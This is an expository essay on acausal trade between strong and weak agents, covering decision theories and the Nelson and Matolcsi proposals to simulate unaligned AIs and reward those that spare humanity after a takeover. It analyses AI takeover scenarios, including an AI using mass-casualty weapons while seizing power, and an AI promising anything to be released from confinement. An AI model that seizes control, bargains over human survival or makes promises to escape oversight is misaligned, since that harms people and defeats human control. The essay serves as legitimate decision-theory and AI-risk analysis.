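# Bargaining power and stability in acausal deals between strong and weak agents

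## What is an acausal deal between unequal agents?

An acausal deal, which most writers call "acausal trade", is an exchange between agents who have no causal contact. They cannot send messages, hand over goods or punish a partner who fails to deliver, so each acts on what it can infer about the other's choice. The topic draws on decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and bargaining theory, which studies how agents divide what they gain by working together.

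The idea of an acausal deal grew out of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, an idea he called superrationality. Gary Drescher later developed it for agents similar enough that each can guess the other's behaviour from its own. A reference entry on the forum LessWrong, *acausal trade*, extends the idea to agents that need not be alike, want the same things or know that the other exists, as long as each can assign a probability to the other's existence. According to the entry, the two sides must still be close enough in power that the weaker can do something worthwhile for the stronger. How close they must be depends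 on what "power" means here, and it can mean at least four things.

*Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) gives an example in which civilisation A values animal welfare and civilisation B values beautiful paperclips. A could make some paperclips in its region in exchange for B raising some happy animals in its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A gets 10 units of what it values if it works only for itself. By giving up one unit, it can make paperclips worth 5 units to B, perhaps because its region has plenty of iron and no better use for it. B's position is symmetrical. If neither helps, each gets 10. If both help, each gets 14. If only A helps, A gets 9 and B gets 15. The two are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and they have no way to enforce a deal.

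The example works only because each side cares about what happens in the other's region. People have similar concerns, such as caring about suffering in distant countries and even about the fate of people long dead. But a distant partner cannot help with some goals. *Acausal trade: different utilities, different trades* (Stuart Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent that wants as many nodes as possible in a network where every node knows every other node's name. A faraway partner could build a second network, but its nodes would not know the names in the first, so the partner has nothing to offer.

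In *Acausal Trade* (2019), Armstrong also distinguishes between a copy of oneself in the next room and a copy in the next universe. He calls only the second case "fully" acausal, because copies in different universes never meet, while those in neighbouring rooms will meet after they have chosen.

### Three routes to a deal

A has a reason to help only if its helping is linked to B's helping. The literature describes three ways this could happen without contact.

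One way to reach a deal is through prediction. A might simulate B, who is simulating A, who is simulating B, and so on, until the two reach an agreement inside the nested simulations. Critch thinks this standard method is inefficient, because nested simulations could run forever, whereas each side can write an argument about the other that validates itself in a few steps. He points to Payor's lemma, a result in the logic of proofs. Let x stand for "both sides cooperate", and suppose that x is true if one can prove that a proof of x would make x true. Then x follows in six lines of logic, with no infinite regress.

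The obvious worry is that one party could back out once the other has committed. The reply in *acausal trade* is that a good enough predictor would foresee this and never commit to that partner. This reply depends heavily on how accurate the predictor is.

An agent that relies on correlation needs to know much less about its partner. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which 20 people receive the same letter. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player gets $5 if all answer D and $38 if all answer C, but a player who alone answers D gets $43. The players learn from the letter that they think alike about odd problems of this kind. A player who answers C therefore learns something about what the others probably answered, without modeling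 any of them in detail.

Oesterheld then sets the game in a very large universe. In one world, where little suffering remains, an agent cares only about reducing suffering. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own values, or 100 units by the values of agents elsewhere who also care about art and science. In another world, full of both art and misery, an art lover faces the reverse choice. If the two think alike, each one's generosity is evidence of the other's, which is the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, distinguishes ECL from trade by mutual simulation because agents in ECL don't actually bargain; they only form beliefs about each other and act.

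The remaining route is updateless choice, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation. *acausal trade* illustrates this with two programs, T, whose goal depends mostly on time, and S, whose goal depends mostly on space. Either might end up running in a region rich in one resource and poor in the other. In a space-rich region, T can do little for its own goal but a great deal for S's. Before anyone knows where T will run, the best program for T's goal may therefore be one that serves S's goal in space-rich regions, provided that S's program serves T's goal in time-rich ones. An agent that chooses this way has a reason to favour a policy on which the strong are generous, because it might have turned out weak, whereas an agent that reasons only from its present strength may have no such reason.

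### What an agent should do against its own copy

An agent's decision theory determines whether any of these routes gives it a reason to act. The standard test is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a version in which each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1.

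Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses by what its act causes. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes this as picking the best distribution over outcomes while holding fixed whatever lies outside the agent's control. The copy's move lies outside the agent's control. Defecting brings 3 more whether the copy cooperates (10 against 7) or defects (4 against 1), so a CDT agent defects, its copy does the same, and both get 4.

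An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news, without holding its copy's move fixed. Cooperating would be evidence that its copy cooperates too, so the agent compares 7 for mutual cooperation with 4 for mutual defection and cooperates. The copy need not be exact. If the two moves match with probability p whichever move the agent makes, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1 + 6p and defecting has one of 10 − 6p, so with these payoffs an EDT agent cooperates when p is above three quarters.

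Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if it were setting its decision procedure's output everywhere the procedure is run or predicted. The best-known member is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). An FDT agent cooperates with its copy because it reasons that both follow the same course of thought. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this result is not new but say their method is, and they consider the method closer to CDT's than to EDT's. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the resemblance precise by treating FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and "cause" includes logical consequence, so the choice of rule counts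 as a cause of the copy's move. The drawback of the second change is that it requires something like a formal theory of logical causality.

This does not make LDT agents kind. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out that an FDT agent defects against a CDT agent, because the FDT agent's decision does not affect what the CDT agent's different procedure produces. FDT is also disputed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a second box, containing a thousand dollars, untouched. He holds that taking both boxes is rational, even when both are transparent and people who take only one tend to end up rich. In his view, FDT conflates faring well with choosing rationally.

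A CDT agent can still join a deal if it suspects that it is the simulated party. Suppose the other player decides by running a simulation of the agent and copying the simulation's move, and the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the original, cooperating lowers its payoff by 3. If it is the simulation, cooperating causes the other player to cooperate, and the original gets 6 more (7 instead of 1, or 10 instead of 4). With the payoffs above, ordinary causal reasoning is enough to show that a CDT agent should cooperate if it assigns a probability above 1/3 to being the simulation.

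The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem, with the acknowledged weakness that the agent must care about its real-world counterpart even if it is itself only a simulation. This holds for an agent that wants paperclips in the real world but not for one that wants pleasant experiences for itself. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) finds a mutually cooperative equilibrium in a related set-up, where two agents watch simulations of their own game before playing. These simulations may contain further simulations. Both agents cooperate unless some simulation has shown the opponent defecting. Neither gains by deviating, because an agent benefits from defecting only in reality, and any given instance of it is overwhelmingly likely to be in a simulation. The same uncertainty about being in a simulation underlies one proposal for getting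 a powerful AI to spare its makers, which is to simulate such AIs and reward those that spare theirs.

The doubt has to be a live one, though. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) shows that, for problems built on simulations and with suitable beliefs about which instance one is, the policies open to a CDT agent include the one that looked best in advance. The same paper notes that a predictor with the agent's source code might compute the probabilities of its acts directly, without sampling its behaviour from repeated simulations. If the partner uses Critch's cheaper method and writes a proof, there may be no simulated agent at all, and a CDT agent that knows this has lost its reason to cooperate. (Treutlein mentions some variants of CDT that cooperate with copies in any case. They are not the standard theory.)

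### Four kinds of weakness

In ordinary bargaining, the weak party is usually the one with fewer resources, because it has less to give. The LessWrong entry's condition probably refers to this kind of weakness. But a deal made wholly by inference also depends on how well each agent can predict the other, whether each believes the other exists, and how well each understands the other. An agent can be weak in one of these respects and strong in another.

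Agents can be unequal in their ability to predict each other. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a game by Vladimir Slepnev between a human and an updateless agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number it wrote; otherwise both get nothing. The human cannot simulate the agent but knows that it will predict his number and choose the best response, so he writes 9 and the agent writes 1. The paper calls this result uncomfortable because the better predictor loses to the "dumber" player, whose inability to simulate the agent has the same effect as moving first.

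This result depends on the human having the right abstract picture of how the agent reasons, and on the agent taking his number as given, so it does not show that ignorance is an advantage in general. Predictive ability also isn't a single scale. The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses a problem where extra computing power appears to hurt the agent that has it. It also describes two programs, one with more computing power and the other with stronger axioms, so that in a sense each can predict what the other will do.

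An agent is also at a disadvantage if potential partners think it unlikely to exist. In Treutlein's model, what agents of type A can offer type B counts only in proportion to B's belief that agents of type A exist. If that belief is zero, no trade takes place. When returns grow with the square root of resources, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the belief, so halving the belief leaves about a quarter of the gains. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly. For example, if a civilisation controls a thousand galaxies but arose through a freak accident, its possible partners, who cannot observe it, will set almost nothing aside for it. A poor civilisation of a very common type may get more. Armstrong makes the same point about agents in general, arguing that an agent has trouble trading if its best partners will conclude that its kind is rare, however much it could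 offer.

Finally, an agent may be hard to understand. Its partner has to work out what it wants, which is easier when its goals are simple or widespread. Making paperclips, for example, is an easier goal to work out than a human idea of a good life. The partner also has to work out what the agent would do, and great intelligence can make this harder. If weaker agents can't follow its reasoning, an agent may intend to keep its side of the deal but have no way to show it. In Slepnev's game, the human's 9 counted because he was transparent to his opponent.

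### What there is to bargain over

Two terms from bargaining theory help in setting out what is at stake. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal, and the surplus is what the parties gain together over it. In the example of A and B, the disagreement point was 10 for each and the surplus was 8, of which each got 4. (Adding the two gains assumes a common unit for animals and paperclips. Oesterheld makes an assumption of this kind provisionally and admits that comparing utility across agents is hard.)

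Now suppose B is ten times richer, with 100 units from its own region, while A still has 10. A can still give up one unit to provide B with 5, and B can give up as many units as it likes at the same rate. If B gives up 0.2 of a unit, A gets back what it gave up and B keeps nearly all the benefit, ending with 104.8. If B gives up 5 units, A ends with 34 and B with the 100 it started with. Any amount in between leaves both better off. Nothing specified so far determines which amount they should choose, and B's wealth does not obviously entitle it to the low end.

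Treutlein observes that where no real bargaining happens, it is unclear what counts as the outcome without a compromise, which is the starting point for a deal. The natural candidate is the outcome where each agent pursues its own values locally. Another is the outcome where each agent chooses its fallback to improve its bargaining position, which allows threats before bargaining begins.

A deal between a strong and a weak party raises four questions. What does the weak party have that the strong one wants and cannot get without it? How do they split the surplus, when many splits would leave both better off? If B could make things that A hates, and offered not to in return for something, would that be trade or extortion? And would B still keep its side of the deal after learning that it was the rich one, or after finding a thousand other civilisations willing to make paperclips in return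 for less?

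## What can a weak party offer that a strong one cannot take?

When two agents share a world, the stronger one often doesn't need a deal, because it can take what the weaker one has. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, considers an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips and has taken over the world from its makers. Soares argues that the AI will spare them only if it expects to end up with more paperclips by doing so. Some people had suggested that such an AI might leave humanity a few stars if it followed logical decision theory (LDT), but LDT doesn't make agents kind.

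A weak party can offer something a strong one cannot take if it has resources somewhere the strong party doesn't control, such as a distant region or a possible world where events went differently. It can offer less if it asks for something the strong party loses little by giving up, or if the strong party's values have diminishing returns, so that its last planet matters much less to it than its first. But even a small concession has to be compensated. A strong party that values paperclips could make many of them from a single star system, so someone has to make up for the loss if it gives that system up.

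The weak party also can't make a deal worthwhile by giving back part of what the strong party gave up. Soares imagines that humans ask the AI for half of the "universe-shard", the part of the universe that Earth could reach before cosmic expansion or an alien civilisation gets in the way. In return, they promise to run many simulations of the AI in their half and to reward the simulated AIs with 1% of the shard if they were generous. If the AI accepts, it ends up with 0.51 shards, the half it kept plus the 1% it gets back, instead of the whole shard it would have had by refusing. However many simulations the humans run, they would have to return more than they received to make the AI better off.

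### From deterrence to payment

The best-known proposal finds the payment in worlds where humans kept control of their AI. Rolf Nelson put forward an early version on the SL4 message board in 2007, and developed it in a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). (Elga, a philosopher, had described a similar way of deterring a human villain. He concluded that a rational villain should give in, though he wasn't entirely comfortable with that.)

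Nelson imagines that Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would mistakenly build a rogue AI that cares only about keeping its reward signal on. Nobody can tell in advance which of them is competent, so they toss a coin. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will also build Bob's rogue AI and feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won. If the rogue AI then treats people decently, it keeps its reward. Otherwise the friendly AI shuts it off.

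The rogue AI has the same evidence whoever won the toss. Nelson sets its expected reward at 1 if it takes over without regard for people and at 0.999 if it leaves them reasonable freedom. Let q be the AI's probability that it is in Alice's simulation. If it leaves people reasonable freedom, it gets 0.999 whether or not it is in the simulation. If it disregards them, it gets 1 outside the simulation and nothing inside it, so its expected reward is 1 − q. The AI therefore does better to leave people reasonable freedom if q is above 0.001.

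Nelson also proposed an "Open Promise", which people could make before they knew its content. After building a friendly AI, they would ask it to find the most useful promise they could have made beforehand, and then keep that promise. The promise could use at most 0.00001 of their later resources, and it had to raise humanity's expected utility by at least the same factor. Lowering the chance of extinction from 50% to below 49.9995% would qualify. He thought the whole strategy would probably fail but was worth trying given the stakes.

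Nick Bostrom briefly mentions the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and calls it "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might act to please whoever is running it. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the argument directly to the AI and includes Nelson's scheme, in which a friendly AI tests possible young rogue AIs.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) replaces most of the deterrence with payment. Suppose humanity builds an AI that shares its values and then settles a large part of the universe. Humanity could use a small fraction of its resources to simulate societies on the verge of building advanced AI. In some of these simulations, an AI with other goals takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next. To earn a reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave the humans unharmed,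 and bind itself to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must bind itself early, before it can work out whether it is in a simulation. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, it can expect at most a server to run on.

If humanity fails and such an AI takes over in reality, it faces the same choice as the simulated AIs, provided it can't tell that it isn't one of them. Sparing humans means giving up one planet if its world is real and gaining 10 if its world is a simulation. Matolcsi regards this as an acausal deal between the worlds where humans succeed and the worlds where they fail, and acknowledges that it involves no trick, despite his title. Humans in the worlds where they succeed give up planets so that humans in the other worlds survive.

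He gives rough figures for what he would offer the AI. He would give it the full 10 planets for leaving people alone, reduced in proportion to how many it killed while taking over. He would give it 2 planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran their uploaded minds in a virtual world, provided that the uploads had experiences like ours. Improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to could earn the AI another 10.

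A modest request also helps with the problem of specifying what humans want. Soares argues that humans couldn't do this precisely enough for an alien mind to deliver it. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what its simulators would reward, much as it learned to predict what its trainers would reward. That reply seems right for a request to leave people alone, which the AI could satisfy without a theory of what makes a life good.

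### The break-even point

Whether the AI should accept depends on how often humans win. Let p be the share of the relevant worlds in which they do, and 1 − p the share in which the AI does. Suppose the AI gives up c planets in every world it controls and receives R planets in every world that humans control. If it values planets linearly, so that two are exactly twice as good as one, it gains when

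pR > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(R + c).

Suppose the AI receives 10 planets if humans win (R = 10) and gives up one if they don't (c = 1). The AI expects to gain from the deal only if the probability p that humans win is above 1/11, or about 9%. If humans win half the time, the AI expects to gain 5 planets and lose half of one. If they win one time in twenty, it expects to gain half a planet and lose 0.95 of one, so it refuses.

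The winners can respond to low odds by offering more. At p = 1/1000, they must offer just over 999 planets for each one they ask for. If they ask for c planets and can give at most N, the lowest workable p is c/(N + c), which is close to c/N when N is much larger than c. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could therefore obtain a single planet even at very long odds.

Nelson's threshold is an instance of the same formula, with c = 0.001 and R = 0.999. The winners give up much less to provide the reward in his case, because his AI's goal is its own reward signal, not planets, and they can satisfy that goal almost completely by running one program.

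The number of simulations doesn't appear in the formula, although the proposal seems to rely on there being many. Suppose the winners run S simulations in each world they control and give r planets to each AI that cooperates. An AI that finds itself in control of Earth should give odds of pS to 1 − p that it is in a simulation. Cooperating is worthwhile when pSr > (1 − p)c. But Sr is the total number of planets the winners give, R, so the condition is the same as before. Soares and several others made this point in the comments on Matolcsi's post. Matolcsi agrees that to an AI that maximises expected planets, a million simulations with 10 planets each are worth no more than one simulation with 10 million. He would still run the million, because he thinks the first AI to take over may not maximise expected planets so consistently and may respond to the high odds of being simulated.

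The humans have to gain as well. Let v be the number of planets they would give up in a world they control to save one Earth in a world they lost. They gain when (1 − p)v > pR. Both sides gain only if R lies between c(1 − p)/p and v(1 − p)/p, which is possible only when v > c. At even odds, paying 10 planets makes sense only for people who value a saved Earth at more than 10 extra planets.

The deal creates a surplus because many people would much rather have one living Earth in a lost world than a few more planets in a world that already has billions. If humans valued planets linearly, as the AI does, and didn't care which world they were in, every planet the AI gained would be one they lost, and there would be nothing to share. Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible. He supports it because he also gives weight to ordinary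 morality, including the wish that his friends and their children live.

### Paying an AI whose goals are unknown

The winners also have to know what to offer. Soares, replying to a comment on his post, objects that not every rogue AI will want paperclips. Perhaps 1% of worlds survive, 1% fill with paperclips, 1% with giant gold obelisks, and so on. Survivors would struggle to work out what had killed the others, and they would have many AIs to trade with.

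But the dilution affects both sides of the bargain. Suppose an AI with a particular goal controls a fraction f of the lost worlds, and the winners promote that goal in a fraction g of the worlds they control. The AI gains when pgR > (1 − p)fc. If g equals f, they cancel, leaving the original condition, pR > (1 − p)c. For example, suppose there are 1,000 lost worlds, each with an AI that has a different goal, and 1,000 won worlds, in each of which the winners pick one of these goals at random. On average, one won world makes 10 planets' worth of paperclips, and one lost world has a paperclip maximiser that gives up a planet, so the exchange is still 10 for 1.

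This depends on the winners sampling the AIs' goals accurately. If they give resources to a goal only a tenth as often as it occurs, they have to give ten times as much each time. Matolcsi thinks they could get a good sample by simulating how such AIs come about, though he worries a little that he has the argument wrong.

Soares pressed the point in the comments, arguing that the winners can only sample from histories that look plausible to them, and that nearly all of these may never have happened. If the plausible histories outnumber the real ones by a factor of 2 to the power of 50, the payments to real AIs shrink by the same factor. He withdrew this argument after discussing it privately with Matolcsi, because winners could wait until they found a real alien species about to launch a rogue AI and use that as their sample. Even a broad sample would work, as long as the AIs couldn't predict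 any difference between the sampled goals and those of real AIs. Soares still thought that the scheme amounts to aliens buying humans from the AI, and that our resulting future is more likely to be weird than nice. But he conceded that the share of aliens who would pay because of an agreement, rather than on a whim, is not vanishingly small.

Some goals may be too repugnant to support in a deal. Matolcsi considers this more likely than several of the other difficulties, since an AI trained on human data may have strong preferences about what happens to humans or other sentient beings. He would look for a substitute. For example, if the AI loved fox-hunting, he might offer it 30 planets instead of 10 on the condition that it hunted only robot foxes. Some AIs may have goals with no acceptable substitute, which would rule out a deal.

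### How rare can the winners be?

Matolcsi quotes an objection from Soares based on the size of a star system, which is roughly one part in 2^75 (40 billion trillion) of the reachable universe. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches. If humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, it survives in only one branch in 2^75. The survivors could hardly secure one star system for the other branches, even if they gave up everything they had. This is the c/N limit, with p and c/N both equal to 2^−75.

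p could be very small even though many people think humanity has a reasonable chance. Soares distinguishes how confident someone is that humans will succeed from the share of branches in which they do. Whether ordinary efforts are enough to align an AI may depend on facts about computer science that are the same in every branch. Someone who doesn't know these facts might reasonably put the chance of success at 20%, but the true share of surviving branches could still be close to 0 or close to 1.

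The strength of the low-odds objection therefore depends on which p the AI uses. If the AI cares only about branches that exist and has learned that nearly all of them were lost, it has almost nobody to trade with. An updateless AI would keep using its earlier estimate and could make a deal with humans in a possibility it now knows to be false, so the objection is much weaker against it.

Matolcsi replies that the partner need not be a branch that split off from ours recently. It could have split off 200 years ago, or be any civilisation similar enough to have had the same idea. The winners could simulate civilisations even less prepared than ours, so that an AI that takes over from an incompetent civilisation might suspect that it is in such a simulation and that more competent civilisations exist outside. They could also simulate smaller universes, to suggest that the real one is much richer.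 He also considers tampering with the simulated AI's estimate of p, so that a real AI couldn't trust its own low estimate, though he has doubts about the ethics of that. Ryan Greenblatt notes in a comment on the post that adjusting the simulations in these ways matters only for an AI that follows causal decision theory or reasons badly about such things.

Soares thinks that people who split off from us recently would care most about us because they are nearly the same people, but that if we die, almost all of them die too. Counting those who split off long ago adds more survivors, but in his view they have more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

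Greenblatt and Matolcsi answer with an argument about Soares himself, who works on reducing the risk from AI. Tiny quantum events decided whether he or somebody else was born. If his existence lowers the risk by only one in 10 billion, such events changed the outcome in about one branch in 10 billion, which is far more than one in 2^75. Greenblatt calls the argument a bit messy, because one person's work may make a difference only if the underlying facts are favourable, in which case the average over those facts is a poor guide to the unfavourable case.

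Soares replied that 75 was the point at which survivors could no longer trade for a star, and that he had never meant it as an estimate. He accepted that 75 well-chosen coincidences could very likely have saved us if they had started 50 years earlier. Starting from 2024, and assuming that Earth really is doomed, he guessed that it would take more, but said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

If p is one in 10 billion, the winners would have to give up about 10 billion star systems for each one they wanted. They could do this easily, since that is only about one part in 4 trillion of their resources. If human civilisations never win, they have nothing to offer. One commenter on Matolcsi's post says these trades may multiply whatever success humans have, but they don't replace it. Greenblatt thinks more competent aliens might give up resources on our behalf even if humans never win. Soares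 expects the premiums for this kind of insurance to be high, because the civilisations that contribute to it would tend to fail together.

### The cost of delay

If the AI spares Earth, it may lose more from the delay to its expansion into space than from giving up the planet. The fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would probably make it uninhabitable. If the AI has to work around people, it will launch its probes later, and the expansion of the universe will have carried some galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable total.

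Ten planets would not compensate for the loss of three galaxies, so the winners would have to offer much more, but the same formula applies. Matolcsi allows for a further loss to alien civilisations that expand toward us, and puts the total loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. He thinks enough people would care about saving everyone they know to offer one part in 10 million. This is again 10 times the loss, so p must exceed 1/11. With Ord's figure alone, the offer is 500 times the loss and p need only exceed 1/501.

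At the one-in-10-billion odds from the argument about Soares, however, the winners couldn't offer enough for a year's delay, because even on Ord's figure they would need about two universes. Matolcsi says that at odds of about one in a billion, it already becomes difficult to offer enough to keep humans physically alive. The deal is therefore much more sensitive to p than it looks when it involves only a single planet.

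The delay could be shorter than a year. Matolcsi points out that the AI might want to think for a while before sending out probes it could lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars. But another commenter argues that delay is risky, because somebody might build a rival AI or an asteroid might hit during the extra year. An AI that stands to gain nearly the whole universe would give up a lot to avoid even a small chance of losing it. Nelson raised this difficulty in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). If the AI's values are linear in resources, and even a tiny concession requires a significant minimum sacrifice or risk, the two sides may be unable to cooperate at all.

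Much of this risk comes during the takeover. An AI in a hurry might decide that weapons of mass destruction are the quickest way to win, and the prospect of receiving a few planets fewer in the deal wouldn't dissuade it. Matolcsi accepts this. His proposal gives the AI a reason not to hunt down survivors in places that no longer matter to its victory, but it may not prevent billions of deaths before that.

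### Rival simulators and reluctant winners

The AI might also suspect that somebody else is simulating it. Soares asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than, for instance, filling the universe with corkscrews or simply being good at achieving one's own goals. Nelson listed a similar failure in 2012, in which other simulation arguments might completely outweigh this one and leave the AI's behaviour hard to influence or predict.

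Matolcsi thinks that descendants of humans are among the most likely to simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and that few other hypotheses would be as plausible to the AI. The AI's decision about how to treat humans depends on what the simulators reward, not on how many kinds of simulators there might be. Simulators who don't care how it treats humans have no effect on the decision. If some reward cruelty and others kindness, they cancel out only to the extent that the expected rewards are equal. The proposal would have a problem if hostile simulators were as common and as generous as friendly ones, but nobody in the debate has given a reason to expect that.

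One commenter suggests that the AI could counter with simulations of its own. After winning, it could simulate its younger self so many times that any young AI would expect to be in one of those simulations rather than a human one. Matolcsi answers that running simulations takes few resources, but rewarding the AIs in them takes many. Humans may be willing to give several planets to save one Earth. An AI with linear values has no such reason to give planets to a copy, since it would have that many fewer for itself. Its simulations could sway a young AI that decides by the probability that humans are simulating it, but not one that decides by how many planets it can expect to get.

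Competing offers could do more damage. Soares imagines an AI in another lost world that offers two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. If the paperclip maximiser can trade as many planets as it likes at this rate, it gives up two planets' worth of paperclips by sparing Earth, instead of one. With the human offer still at 10, the break-even point rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

Soares doubts that the winners would find it worthwhile to give up resources for such a deal. He guesses that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two half-sized ones, so splitting resources between worlds loses some of their value even before transaction costs. A commenter thinks this is badly wrong, and would prefer a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including the commenter's loved ones, to a 1% chance of any possible future and a 99% chance of extinction.

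The winners need not all agree, though. If they divided the universe equally among the people alive today, Matolcsi calculates that the shares of 80 people would be enough to make up for the AI giving up one part in 100 million. Some more people would have to contribute to allow for poor odds and to leave the AI better off. This seems a strong reply as long as individuals can use their shares as they like. It would fail if everyone came to hold the same values and those values ruled out the trade.

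Another doubt is that people who fear for their lives today might promise a few planets, but their descendants, having survived, could see no reason to hand them over. One commenter compares this to a child who vows to spend all his future money on comic books. Matolcsi answers that a rich adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures. The commenter is not persuaded, because a fraction that seems trivial to us may not seem trivial to people who can turn every planet into something they value. Nelson shared this worry and added that people might keep a vague promise in a convenient way that achieved nothing.

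But the AI doesn't need to be certain that the winners will deliver the reward. If it thinks they will with probability h, it multiplies the reward by h, and the break-even value of p becomes c/(hR + c). With h at one half, an offer of 10 planets works when p is above 1/6. Doubt about the winners raises this break-even value, but only extreme doubt rules out a deal.

The winners might also find a way to get what they want using fewer resources. They could recreate Earth in their own universe, or run simulations in which its people survive, without giving an AI anything. This might satisfy someone who wants certain kinds of lives to exist, but someone who wants the people in the lost world not to die there has to give something to the AI that controls that world.

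### A planet or half the universe

Both sides of this debate sometimes discuss whether an AI would "spare" humanity without saying how much it would have to give up. In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt agrees that decision theory gives a rogue AI no reason to hand over a large share of the universe. But he thinks it somewhat likely that such an AI would use a tiny share, between a millionth and a trillionth, for what living humans want. He argues that Soares sets out to refute this claim but fails, and complains that much of the post is about requests for half the universe instead.

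The break-even formula shows how much these claims differ. The table gives the smallest p at which an AI with linear values would accept, first if the winners give up one part in 10 million of their resources and then if they give up everything.

| What humans ask for | Cost to the AI, as a share of the reachable universe | Smallest p if winners pay one part in 10 million | Smallest p if winners pay everything |
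|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 1 in 40 billion trillion | about 1 in 4 million billion | about 1 in 40 billion trillion |
| A year's delay (Ord's figure) | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 501 | about 1 in 5 billion |
| A year's delay (Matolcsi's upper figure) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 11 | about 1 in 100 million |
| Half the universe | 1 in 2 | more than 99.9999% | 1 in 3 |

The trade in the last row is worse than it looks. If humans have a one in three chance of winning, they would have to give up the whole universe in the worlds they win to get half of it in the worlds they lose. At even odds, they would exchange half for half. Nearly all the surplus comes from the first planet, because a person might give up 10 planets to save the only living Earth in another world, but has much less reason to give up more for the billions of galaxies around it.

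At the end of his post, Soares grants that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. He also allows that aliens with plenty of matter and steeply diminishing returns might trade some of it to have a few species spared. He doesn't expect humans to get anything by trading on their own behalf. He thinks it is simpler to hope that the AI will store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens it meets at the edge of its territory, a hope that depends on the aliens' kindness rather than the AI's decision theory.

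The large request becomes more realistic if the AI has diminishing returns. Matolcsi considers an AI that wants only to survive or to finish a limited task. It has little use for most of the universe, so he would ask it to hand over power to a new AI that shares human values but also protects it. In the simulations, an AI that did this would be sure to survive. One that only spared the humans would have a 50% chance, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most a 25% chance.

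Suppose such an AI thinks it is in a simulation with probability q, and would survive in reality whatever it chose. Its chance of survival is then 1 if it hands over power, 1 − q/2 if it only spares people, and at most 1 − 3q/4 if it harms them. Unless q is negligible, this favours handing over the universe. Matolcsi suggests that the AI could instead keep the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy survive, but he doesn't know which option it would prefer. Lowering an AI's chance of survival because it kept power also looks more like a penalty than the offer of 10 planets did.

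New posts were still linking to Matolcsi's proposal in 2025 and 2026. The title question of one, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), matters most for AIs with limited goals of this kind.

An AI with linear values would give humans half the universe only in exchange for something it valued more. Its freedom might qualify, if humans still had it confined when they made the offer. But the AI could promise anything, and humans would have to decide whether to release it before it had kept its promise.

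## Can a weak party make its side depend on what the strong party does?

An acausal deal needs conditionality, which means that one party's action depends on what the other would in fact do. If a weak party would hand over something whatever the strong party did, the strong party has no reason to do anything in return, even if what it receives is very valuable.

Newcomb's problem shows that one party can influence another's choice even if its own action depends only slightly on that choice. The predictor puts $1 million in the first box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the second. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R whatever the agent does. Taking only the first box then brings R × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both brings (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. These amounts are equal when R is 50.05%. At 51%, taking only the first box brings $510,000 on average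 and taking both brings $491,000, so an EDT or LDT agent that values money linearly takes only the first.

Writers on Newcomb's problem have never agreed on how accurate the predictor should be. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor, and an argument by Ahmed and Price about a predictor with 95% accuracy seems to work equally well at 51%.

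At the threshold, the box is full 50.05% of the time for agents who take one box and 49.95% of the time for agents who take both. With $1 million at stake, that gap of 0.1 percentage points is worth an expected $1,000, exactly what the agent gives up by leaving the second box. So the gap has to be large enough to make up for what the agent gives up by cooperating, and a small sacrifice needs only a small gap.

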